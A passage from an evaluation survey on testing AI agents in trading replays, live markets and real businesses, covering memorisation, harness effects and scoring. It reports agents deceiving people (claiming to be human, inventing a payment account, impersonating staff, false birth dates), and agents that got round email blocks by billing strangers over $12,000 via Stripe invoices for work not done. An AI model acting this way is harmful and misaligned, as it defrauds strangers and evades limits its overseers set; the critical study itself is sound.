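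They also tested whether ten models could identify the stock and date despite the masking, using masked data for 200 combinations of the two. No model's first guess at the stock was right more than 3.0 percent of the time. With five guesses, the best model found the right stock in 10.2 percent of cases. No model got both the stock (within five guesses) and the date (to within seven trading days) right in more than 1.5 percent of cases.

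Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the masking effectively cuts the model off from its memory of the stocks. With five guesses among 300 stocks, the best model found the right one about six times as often as the 1.7 percent expected by chance. Each case also covered a single date, whereas an agent follows the same coded stock for up to 548 trading days and has many more chances to recognise it. Still, knowing the stock is of little use without the date, and the models rarely found both.

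News makes masking much harder, and KTD-FIN avoids the problem by leaving news out. rta-bench-1 replaces company names in the headlines in its masked runs and hides the companies' best-known products and people. It also sets every stock's starting price to 100 and adjusts the dollar amounts in headlines to match. Some clues will remain, such as a headline about a pandemic closing factories, which would point to 2020 even with every name removed.

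Wang therefore runs each period with and without real names. Across 43 pairs of runs with the same model, period and seed, average returns were 1.3 percentage points higher with real names. In 38 of the 43 pairs, the portfolio also followed the market more closely when the agent saw the names. Seeing the names seems to have made agents more willing to hold shares, but not better at choosing them.

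A difference between the two versions may not come from remembered prices. An agent that sees a company's real name can also use the fact that it makes computer chips or runs supermarkets, which any human trader would know. Masking removes this legitimate knowledge too, so a masked test may underestimate an agent that uses it well.

Other research suggests that memory can matter more. *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey by Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), summarises a study called Profit Mirage, in which the gains from replays shrank after the models' training cutoffs. But markets also change over time, so part of that decline may have causes other than memory. Comparing masked and named runs avoids this problem because both cover the same days. The safest design uses a period after the cutoff where possible, and adds paired runs and a memory test where it has to use earlier data.

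### Replaying a prediction market

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays four events from January 2026 on the US exchange Kalshi, involving the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York, college football and a professional football game.

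The replay uses records of the offers to buy and sell at each moment. An agent can accept an existing offer or make its own and wait in line behind earlier ones. Accepting an offer to sell at 50 cents adds a fee of 1.75 cents, so the purchase makes money on average only if the event's true probability is above 51.75 percent. If the agent instead offers to buy at that price and someone accepts, the fee is 0.44 cents.

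Arora and Malpani gave each agent $1,000 per event. GPT-4.1 nano, an old and small model, lost 2.77 percent overall, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13 percent. The random program lost less mostly because it traded less, 83 contracts compared with 2,077. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67 percent, but nearly all of its profit came from the Bitcoin event. A test with four events and one weak model shows very little about how well current agents would do.

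Memorization is an even greater problem with event contracts than with shares, because a model that has memorized who won a football game can predict what every contract on the result will pay. New models will therefore need to be tested on events that happened after their training data ends.

### Live tests

In a live test, the agent decides before the outcome exists, so neither a faulty timestamp nor the model's memory can reveal it. However, a benchmark described as "live" does not necessarily test agents this way.

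*AI-TRADER* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in three markets. The agents received only current prices, their holdings and a set of tools, and had to find any news themselves. They traded US stocks every hour, and Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies once a day. In each market, the paper compared them with an index or a fund that tracks one.

| Market | Period in 2025 | Comparison | Best agent | Agents that beat the comparison |
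|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | October 1 to November 7 | 1.87% | MiniMax-M2, 9.56% | 3 of 6 |
| Chinese stocks | October 1 to November 7 | 1.65% | MiniMax-M2, 1.31% | None |
| Cryptocurrencies | November 1 to 14 | −14.30% | DeepSeek-v3.1, −12.18% | 1 of 6 |

Fan and colleagues infer that agents outperform more easily in markets like that of the US, where shares are easy to trade and policy interferes less. Five weeks is too short to support this, because a single day can have a large effect on the results. On October 10, DeepSeek-v3.1 found news of threatened US tariffs on Chinese goods and cut technology stocks from about 99 to 70 percent of its portfolio. The Nasdaq fell by more than 3 percent that day. Later that month, the same model relied on one news report about the Chinese market, moved into banks and energy companies, and missed a rally.

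It is also unclear whether the test was fully live. Fan and colleagues present the results as live, but they describe price and search tools that depend on a "current simulated time". The search tool is supposed to return only information available up to that time. A fully live test would not need this restriction, because later information would not exist yet. To confirm that the test was live, a reader would need timestamped records showing that each agent decided before the prices moved.

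*LiveOption*'s published results come from a replay of 2025. In its longest task, agents held shares for a year and added options to them. Using options as insurance gave all eight models a lower return than holding the shares alone, but it reduced the largest fall in value for seven of them. In one of the other two tasks, agents bet on companies' earnings announcements, and in the other they traded options that expired the same day. Every model had a negative median return in both.

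Luo and colleagues chose 2025 partly to limit what models could recall from training, but they note that this works only for models whose training data end earlier. GPT-5.6 Terra's may not, since its sister model GPT-5.6 Luna has a cutoff of February 2026. Terra was also the only model with a positive average return on earnings announcements, at 0.40 percent. The margin of error includes zero, so the result may be luck, but the replay cannot rule out that Terra relied on memory.

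LiveTradeBench (2025) ran for 50 days on US stocks and the prediction market Polymarket. According to a survey by Hua and colleagues, the models divided their money in different ways, and high scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests did not predict their trading results. The survey also covers DeepFund, a live test of fund management in which most models lost money.

Nobody can run those 50 days again, as Wang points out, so a developer who improves an agent has to run the old and new versions side by side over a new period. Evaluators can save the prices, news and replies from a live test so that others can check the scores. But if they later give those records to a new model, the test becomes a replay, and the model's training data may cover that period.

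## Trials with real money and real customers

An agent that trades with pretend money never deals with real buyers or sellers. In a real business, customers press the agent for discounts, somebody has to carry its deliveries inside, and nobody can undo a bad order by resetting the test.

### From an office fridge to a shop and a café

Andon Labs' trials with Anthropic began with a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it as a shop for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff writing on the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The supply side was partly staged, because the agent's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs employees played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

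The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be human and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

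Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report from December, says that weeks at a loss had largely disappeared across four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 had replaced the older model. The agent could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and counts this among the most useful changes.

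A second agent, which acted as the shopkeeper's manager, was less useful. After it started, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which may have offset much of the saving on discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of the manager.

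Because so many things changed at once, we cannot tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from better models. The customers' behavior had also changed, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Outsiders were harder on the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

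People also still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved every purchase and stepped in when the agents' dealings with customers became awkward. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, one agent offered them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office. Petersson was judging a machine that his own company operates, and its customers work in the same building.

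Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has to attract customers from the street. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop, with a budget that Resident (2026) puts at $100,000. Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna manages stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money but that its employees were content.

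People also had a part in the shop's best-known decision, the dismissal in August of a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

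Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Many of Mona's mistakes involved physical facts that it could not see. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

The café's first weeks were misleading, and an evaluator who had stopped the trial in May would have recorded a success. That month, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

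### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and could start sub-agents. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

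They could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something that a customer could not get by simply asking a chatbot.

The table combines the fifteen results that Andon Labs published with the revenue that Faisal reports. Spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Losses of its five businesses | Total loss | Mean loss | Sales | Revenue | Spending |
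|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $447 | $89 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $1,013 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $1,282 | $256 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and ranked first. Astra came closest to doing that. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. Andon Labs itself concluded that Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data. Such pessimism suited a 77-hour contest but would not help an owner who wanted a business.

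Ten of the fifteen businesses sold nothing, so their losses equal what they spent. Fable's Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy-code reports for building permits, came closest to covering its costs. It took in $316 and lost $134, recovering about 70 percent of what it spent. Overall, Fable earned back 41 cents of each dollar it spent and Neon earned back 9 cents. A ranking by share of spending recovered would have put Fable first and Astra last.

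All 12 sales came through Google ads. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent and the same average price, Fable would have taken in about $1,640, just short of the $1,711 it spent. If serving the extra customers had cost nothing, Fable's mean loss would have been about $14, and it would have beaten Astra.

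The gap between Astra and Fable could easily be luck. Their ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 64 of these (25 percent) give a gap between the means at least as large as the real one. Astra's lead over Neon is much harder to explain by luck, since only 4 of the 252 ways to split their results give a gap as large as the real one. A single business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of Fable's total loss.

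Even this check assumes that the five businesses are independent trials of a model. They all opened in the same week, just before Christmas, and Fable's Santa Picked Up, which made four sales, might have made none in February. A model may also make the same mistake in all five businesses.

### Agents with few limits on whom they could contact

Bottleneck Labs had given agents much more freedom earlier in the year. In its first trial, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over a phone app that was already on sale and had 61 users. The agent had $350, a computer, 24 hours and instructions to grow the business as much as possible.

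The agent made some sound changes to the app but could not advertise it, because bot detection blocked it and it could not log in to the advertising accounts. It then set up a $99.50 campaign with 50 paid testers to raise the number of users, and encouraged the testers to buy the app. It also repeatedly emailed people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, finally making the app free. The app gained five users and no revenue.

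Faulty equipment partly explains the result, but not the agent's attempt to buy users. A fault in the bank's software kept the agent from using one of its payment cards, and Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested this properly. The agent also lost three of its 24 hours when the computer ran out of memory.

The second trial, which ran seven agents for 72 hours, also produced no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Across all seven, Bottleneck Labs counted 2,797 emails and 11 genuine visitors. Most agents spent more time asleep than working, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row.

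Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checks public code for faults. It emailed free reports to programmers who had not asked for them, until its email provider cut it off. It subscribed to another provider, which also blocked it. It then sent 50 invoices through Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices directly to customers. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and came to $12,350, all for work that the agent had not done. Grok 4.5 got around its email limit the same way and sent invoices totaling $81, which brought the total for the two agents to $12,431.

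Grok had already collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers to sell them a CV-writing service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's run only after strangers wrote in about the spam, so the trial in effect relied on the people the agents harmed to report problems.

Bottleneck Labs ran both trials, wrote the instructions, chose which episodes to describe, and published the results itself. But it released the agents' full records from the second trial, so readers can check the quotations and the counts. Each model ran only once, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen would send invoices again.

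### What the designer has to decide

These choices affected the results at least as much as the models did. In the table, *inference* means the computing needed to run the model.

| | Bottleneck Labs, first trial | Bottleneck Labs, second trial | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 hours | 72 hours | 77 hours |
| Money | $350 | $300 per agent | $1,000 per business |
| Starting point | An app with 61 users | No business | No business |
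| Unsolicited messages | Many | Many, until the company stepped in | Banned |
| Revenue | $0 | $0 | $826 |
| Inference in the headline loss | Apparently | Yes | No |

A short trial can reward behaviour that would hurt a lasting business, such as giving an app away to gain users. MMM-Bench's 24-hour delivery rule helps fit sales into a short trial, but it rules out businesses that need longer to serve their customers. A trial of a café or shop needs to run for months, at least until the curiosity of the first weeks has worn off.

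**Spending limits.** A fixed budget limits the evaluator's losses but not the harm to others. The seven agents in the second Bottleneck trial spent about $360 in total, but one of them billed strangers for more than $12,000. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so every purchase went through a person. This is safer, but it tests the agent and the person together.

Faisal writes that MMM-Bench allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a human. An evaluator should list in advance what people may do, such as carrying boxes or proving their identity to a bank, and record each time they do it. The evaluator should also record unpaid help from outsiders. In the first Bottleneck trial, for example, the founder of a patients' group posted about the app on his forum after a bot check had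 blocked the agent.

Limiting one channel is not enough to protect strangers, because Qwen and Grok switched to another. The harness should enforce a single limit on contacts with strangers across all channels, and a person should approve any invoice to someone who has not placed an order. Public officials need protection too. PYMNTS reported that Mona pretended to be Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department.

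MMM-Bench's ban on unsolicited sales prevents the most obvious abuse but leaves others. Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Results from trials with different rules on such conduct are not comparable.

If the score counts a sale in the 76th hour but leaves out the customer's refund in the 80th, it overstates the profit. An evaluator can stop new orders at the deadline and wait for the refund period to end before calculating the score. Refunds should also count against the agent. Otherwise, it could give refunds in place of discounts, as Project Vend's manager did.

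The first Bottleneck agent's bank balance fell by $99.50, but the company put the loss at $447. The other $347 or so was presumably the cost of running the model. In the second trial, inference cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each agent had available to invest.

Andon Labs did not publish the inference cost for MMM-Bench. At the second Bottleneck trial's hourly rate, running 15 businesses for 77 hours would have cost about $6,400, more than twice their combined loss of $2,742. This is a rough estimate because the models and software differ. An owner has to pay for inference, so a test of whether an agent can support itself must include that cost. To compare business decisions, evaluators can report profit both before and after inference costs, since the price of running a model may change soon after the test.

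### Whether simulated success predicts real success

GPT-5.6 Sol had the fourth-best result on Andon Labs' September leaderboard for the simulated *Vending-Bench 2*, but it earned nothing in the two Bottleneck trials. A high simulated score therefore does not guarantee real income. These results do not show that the simulation ranks models wrongly, however, because all seven models in the second trial tied with no real revenue, which neither confirms nor contradicts any ranking.

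The September leaderboard is older than all three models in MMM-Bench, so the comparison has to use their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra led the simulation, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in MMM-Bench. However, the two tests reward opposite behaviour. An idle agent slowly loses its money to the daily fee in the simulation, but would have won MMM-Bench. Even if all three models had finished in the same order in both tests, that would happen by chance one time in six.

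Knowing a model's family is also a poor substitute for knowing its exact version. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of the older Opus 5. A real-world result for one of them would therefore be weak evidence of the other's simulated score.

*Vending-Bench 2* supplies customers by formula, and the agent has to stock what they want at a good price. Most of the real businesses failed at an earlier stage, because hardly anyone came. Agents eventually made money where customers were already there, as in Anthropic's office, but lost money in the shop, the café and the online businesses, where they had to find customers. This pattern comes from a few trials with different models, but it suggests that simulated scores may be better at predicting how well an agent runs an established business than how well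 it starts a new one.

Trials that last a few days cannot show how well an agent runs a business. MMM-Bench produced 12 sales in all, too few to tell a good business from a lucky one. The café's trade looked healthy in May but poor by November. The number of businesses matters as much as the length of the trial. If results varied as much as they did in MMM-Bench, an evaluator would need about 25 businesses per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable.

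A better test would use the same model versions in the simulation and the real trial. Evaluators could randomly assign the models to vending machines in similar offices, run the machines for several months under the same rules on human help, then compare the models' ranking by profit with their ranking in the simulation. Office vending machines suit this test because the simulation imitates the same kind of business, and because an agent selling snacks to walk-up customers has little reason to email strangers.

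## Fixing the instructions, tools, memory and budget

A comparison between a simulated shop and a real one is fair only if both runs use the same model version and the same harness. A score measures the model and harness together, so changing either can reorder a leaderboard.

### How much the harness changes a score

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. Their live test, Agent Market Arena, paired each of four harnesses with each of five models. From August 1 to September 30, 2025, all 20 combinations traded Tesla and BioMarin shares, Bitcoin and Ether with pretend money. Once a day, every agent received the same prices and news summaries and chose to buy, sell or hold.

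Trading harnesses often contain several agents. Hua and colleagues classify them by how the agents are arranged, how their outputs become one decision, and how the system changes with experience. The four in this test differ in all these ways:

- InvestorAgent is a single agent that keeps a memory of its past trades.
- TradeAgent has analysts and researchers debate before a trader agent decides.
- HedgeFundAgent passes the views of 16 specialist agents, some modelled on famous investors, to two managers.
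- DeepFundAgent combines news and price analysis with a record of how its portfolio has changed.

The table shows their returns on Tesla, whose shares rose 46.9 percent over the two months.

| Harness | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 33.0% | 40.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.9% |
| TradeAgent | −4.3% | −38.7% | 21.9% | −6.6% | −5.4% |
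| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% |
| DeepFundAgent | 13.9% | −5.5% | −8.0% | −15.4% | −7.0% |

Of the five models, GPT-4.1 did best in InvestorAgent and worst in TradeAgent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite.

Qian and colleagues conclude from charts that the harness affected results more than the model did. The next table, calculated from their published returns, shows how much of the variance in returns is associated with the harness and how much with the model. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two and from luck.

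| Asset | Harness | Model | Harness, leaving out HedgeFundAgent | Model, leaving out HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 71% | 4% | 51% | 10% |
| BioMarin | 83% | 7% | 33% | 36% |
| Bitcoin | 34% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Ether | 86% | 1% | 27% | 6% |

Across all four harnesses, the harness has the larger share for every asset. But HedgeFundAgent's return, volatility and largest loss were identical with all five models. Qian and colleagues suggest that its many sub-agents reduce the differences between models. It seems unlikely that five models would agree so closely for two months, so fixed rules or a software fault may have determined the decisions. Without HedgeFundAgent, the harness has the larger share for two assets and the model for the other two. The test shows that the harness matters a great deal, but two months of trading cannot establish that it matters more than the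 model.

*MerchantBench*, the simulated online shop, by contrast, reported average final assets 53.3 percent higher with the more elaborate of two harnesses. It ran eight models in both harnesses, three times each. The simpler harness, ReAct, is a loop with the shop's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, is a general-purpose agent program from Nous Research that adds tools for running code, planning, storing memories and writing reusable procedures. With Hermes, Qwen3.7-Max almost tripled its result and rose from sixth place to first, while Kimi K2.6's result was 4.1 percent lower and it fell from fourth to seventh.

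Qwen3.7-Max's three Hermes runs varied so much that its first place is uncertain, and without that model the average gain falls to 36.5 percent. The same variance calculation on the 16 averages attributes 62 percent of the variance to the model and 21 percent to the harness. These shares depend on which models and harnesses a study includes. The harness will seem to matter most if the harnesses are very different and the models are similar, and the model will seem to matter most in the opposite case.

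The comparison also doesn't show which part of Hermes helped. GPT-5.6 Sol used its code tool to price 50 products with one formula, but GLM-5.2 never ran code and still gained 64 percent. An evaluator would have to add the features one at a time to find the cause.

### Instructions

The instructions should state exactly what the score counts. *Vending-Bench 2* tells the agent that only its bank balance after a year counts, not unrealised profits. Andon Labs clarified this so that agents would know what to optimise. An agent that wasn't told this might sensibly build up stock for the following year and score low because it misunderstood the test.

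The rule also has to match the scoring program. Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but their published formula gives an agent a return of zero on any day it holds. Under that formula, an agent that bought Tesla on the first day and then chose "hold" to keep it would have received no credit for most of the rise.

*E-Commerce Bench* has a subtler mismatch between its instructions and its simulation. The instructions define the score as the bank account plus the platform wallet. Revenue normally takes nine days to reach the wallet, so an agent might conclude that shipping orders in the last week is pointless, but the simulation pays out all remaining revenue when the year ends. In 11 of the 90 runs, orders expired unshipped during the last two weeks or at the final settlement. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to agents giving up on shipping, which the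 instructions may have encouraged.

The wording of the instructions can also steer an agent's strategy. In Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent roughly how many units of each product the machine and storeroom could hold, and told it not to order far more than that. This prevents an expensive mistake, but the trial then cannot show whether the agent would have worked out a sensible order size itself. *E-Commerce Bench* warns agents in their instructions that some suppliers are dishonest, so its fraud results apply to agents that expect fraud.

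Unlike ReAct, Hermes adds its own general instructions. One is to keep working until the task is complete, which could help in a year-long business. Another is not to store facts that will be out of date within a week, which is reasonable for an office assistant but could discourage an agent running a shop from noting current prices. Evaluators can check how much such details matter by running a few models with two or three versions of the instructions.

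### Free information and information the agent must seek

A harness can give the agent information automatically or make it ask. *E-Commerce Bench* gives very little away.

| Information | What the agent pays for it |
|---|---|
| News, the time, a low-balance warning | Nothing |
| Bank balance, warehouse stock, or a store's sales yesterday | 10 simulated minutes each |
| Usual sales range for a type of product | 30 minutes |
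| A supplier's price | 30 minutes per message |
| A product's natural return rate | 10 minutes, but only after buying some |
| How much a type of store can earn | ¥500 to open one, plus its daily costs |
| Number of consecutive days with a negative balance | No tool reports it, so the agent has to keep count |

The last item matters because the tenth such day ends the run. By contrast, *MerchantBench* gives the agent a summary every 12 simulated hours, covering its finances, its store rating, and recent changes in orders and supplier prices. An agent that never checks its suppliers will still learn of a price rise, so the test depends less on whether the agent looks for changes and more on how it responds to them.

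Trading tests involve the same choice. Qian and colleagues gave every agent a news summary written by a small model, GPT-5-nano, and had people check a sample of the summaries. Agents in *AI-TRADER* had to find the news themselves. Giving agents a search tool tests whether they look for the right evidence as well as how well they trade on it. Supplying a summary tests only the trading, so the results are a poor guide to how an agent will perform when it has to do its own research.

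### Charging for time

In a simulation, looking something up takes no time unless the designer assigns it a duration. In Backlund and Petersson's first *Vending-Bench*, each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. Actions in *E-Commerce Bench* also take simulated minutes, so three routine checks every morning use up more than 18 of its 600-minute working days a year.

The time each action takes also favors some ways of working. A message takes 30 minutes whether the agent sends it to one supplier or to ten. Contacting ten suppliers separately would take half the day, so an agent that notices this rule can compare far more offers. A human buyer would also save time by sending one email to everyone, but would then have to read ten replies.

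These time charges probably limited the agents less than one might infer from the 18 days. GPT-5.6 Sol, the busiest model, averaged 3,668 tool calls in a year. Apart from opening a store, no call takes more than 30 minutes, so its calls used at most about half of the year's 219,000 working minutes. Agents could still run out of time on a busy day, but they had plenty to spare over the whole year. To make time scarce, designers would have to raise the charges or shorten the day.

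### Removing old text and keeping notes

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a year of tool results is much longer than that. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a notes tool for this reason. In a benchmark, the rule for removing old text has to be the same for every model, because it determines what each agent can still read about its own past.

*E-Commerce Bench* counts the tokens in the agent's history and acts when the total passes 120,000:

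1. It protects the instructions, the opening message and the two newest exchanges. An exchange is one reply from the model together with all the tool results that follow from it.
2. It removes whole exchanges, starting with the oldest.
3. It stops once it has released at least 60,000 tokens.

Suppose the protected opening text takes 2,000 tokens and every exchange takes 2,400.

| After exchange | Tokens in the history | What the harness removes |
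|---|---|---|
| 49 | 119,600 | Nothing |
| 50 | 122,000 | Exchanges 1 to 25, leaving 62,000 tokens |
| 74 | 119,600 | Nothing |
| 75 | 122,000 | Exchanges 26 to 50, leaving 62,000 tokens |

If the agent agrees a good price with a supplier in exchange 20, it can read that message only until exchange 50. To look up the price after that, it has to have saved it in a note. The agent can store up to 20 notes, each with a title and text, and the removal rule doesn't apply to them. Reading the notes takes 10 simulated minutes and copies them into the history, where the rule can later remove the copy.

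The instructions explain this rule to the agents, including both thresholds, and a counter shows how much space is left, so the agents have fair warning. Even so, only 2.1 percent of their tool calls involved the notes. Evaluators can check during diagnosis whether the agents noted the right things.

Under the same token limit, some models keep many more days of history than others. Claude Opus 4.7 added about 1,250 tokens to its history per simulated day, and Gemini 3.5 Flash added about 6,700. Just after a removal, the remaining 60,000 tokens or so would cover roughly seven weeks of business for Opus 4.7 but only nine days for Gemini. An agent that looks things up more often therefore forgets sooner, unless it takes notes.

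Other benchmarks use quite different rules.

| Harness | When it removes text | What remains | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Vending-Bench* | Continuously | The latest 30,000 tokens | Three kinds of store with no set size limit |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | Above 120,000 tokens | About 60,000 tokens | 20 notes |
| *MerchantBench* with ReAct | At 160,000 tokens, after a reminder to save important facts | The latest 30,000 tokens | One document |
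| *MerchantBench* with Hermes | By Hermes's default rule | A summary by the same model | Memories and reusable procedures |

More memory can make an agent perform worse. When Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with the longer ones. The test used a small model in early 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. Designers can repeat the comparison with just a few runs before settling on a limit.

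### Limits on turns, reasoning and spending

Every run needs a limit on its length in case an agent gets stuck in a loop, but a low limit can change the result, as the 2,000-message limit in the first *Vending-Bench* did. *E-Commerce Bench* allows 4,000 turns, and the longest run used 3,599, so the limit never ended a run. A few trial runs will show how high the limit must be so that it stops only agents that are stuck.

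The model's reasoning setting also needs to be held constant, because more reasoning can lower the score. GLM 5.2 earned an average of ¥301,000 at its "high" setting and ¥115,000 at "max". The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably not luck. The first score ranks sixth of the 18 entries and the second ranks fifteenth. Fan and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible cause is that the model's written reasoning counts toward the 120,000 tokens, so a model that reasons longer loses its history sooner.

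Most leaderboards test each model at a single setting. Fan and colleagues list some models at "max" and others with no setting named, so part of the gap between two models may come from their settings. It would be fairer to try each model at two or three settings in separate trial runs, then use its best setting for the scored runs.

An evaluator can also limit the number of tokens or dollars each model uses. If two models each get $50 per run and one costs a fifth as much per token, the cheaper model can read and write five times as much. A dollar limit suits a business choosing what to buy, while a token limit lets the evaluator compare how well models use the same amount of text. Return per dollar of inference has to be measured separately, in scoring.

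Another option is to charge the agent for its output tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the simulation's instructions set a price of $100 per million. At that price, 10,000 tokens of deliberation would cost the business $1, half the daily fee for the machine. The agent therefore has a reason to save long deliberation for large orders. In *E-Commerce Bench* it has no such reason, because reasoning costs the simulated business nothing.

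### One harness for all, or the best for each

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting test on the prediction market Polymarket, is designed to run every model in the same harness, with identical instructions, tools and schedule. Because only the language model changes, the evaluator can attribute better results over enough forecasts to the model. Backlund and Petersson kept their harness to a basic loop with memory tools because a more complex one might favour certain models.

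However, identical software does not guarantee equal treatment. The token count in *E-Commerce Bench* includes reasoning that a model writes out openly but excludes reasoning that a company returns in encrypted form. Two models that reason at the same length can therefore lose their history at different rates. Developers also usually try out a common harness on particular models while writing it, so it may suit those models better. Fan and several colleagues work for the team that develops Qwen. There is no sign that they tuned the harness to their own models, but a developer's benchmark is more convincing when outsiders repeat it with another harness.

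The argument for testing each model in its best harness is that businesses will use it that way. A company that has chosen Qwen3.7-Max would have little reason to run it in ReAct if the model earns nearly three times as much in Hermes. Using the same harness for every model can also make a capable one look weak, which is a serious error when the test is meant to measure the most an agent could do.

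The drawback is that a model's score then depends partly on how much effort went into finding its best harness. A company may spend months tuning the harness for its own model and only an afternoon on a rival's. Picking the higher of two noisy averages also inflates the score, because the winning harness may have had luckier runs. To limit both problems, evaluators can give every model the same tuning budget, choose its harness on one set of seeds, and score the model on another.

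Evaluators should report both the common-harness and best-harness results if they have the resources. The common harness should be simple and public so that others can add new models later. For the best-harness result, evaluators should publish the instructions, tools, memory rule and limits along with the score. If the two rankings differ, as they do for Qwen3.7-Max, buyers should give more weight to the ranking from the harness closest to the one they plan to use.

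## Scoring results and telling skill from luck

After evaluators have fixed the model and the harness, they have to turn months of trading into a score and decide whether a gap between two scores is more than luck. Both steps can change which model ranks first.

### What to count

Andon Labs counts only cash. This is the easiest measure, but it doesn't count the stock an agent still holds on the last day. *AutoVend*'s 20 machines hold 200 units each, so filling them with goods at 3 yuan a unit costs 12,000 yuan, which is more than the 11,520 yuan between the models that finished fourth and fifth.

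*AutoVend* avoids this problem by counting unsold stock at cost, but stock is worth that much only if someone will buy it. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K3 held 2,158 units of a product that had not sold for about a month, and then ordered 80 more. Each unit counted at full cost until it expired. A stricter score would include only as many units as the business could expect to sell before they expired.

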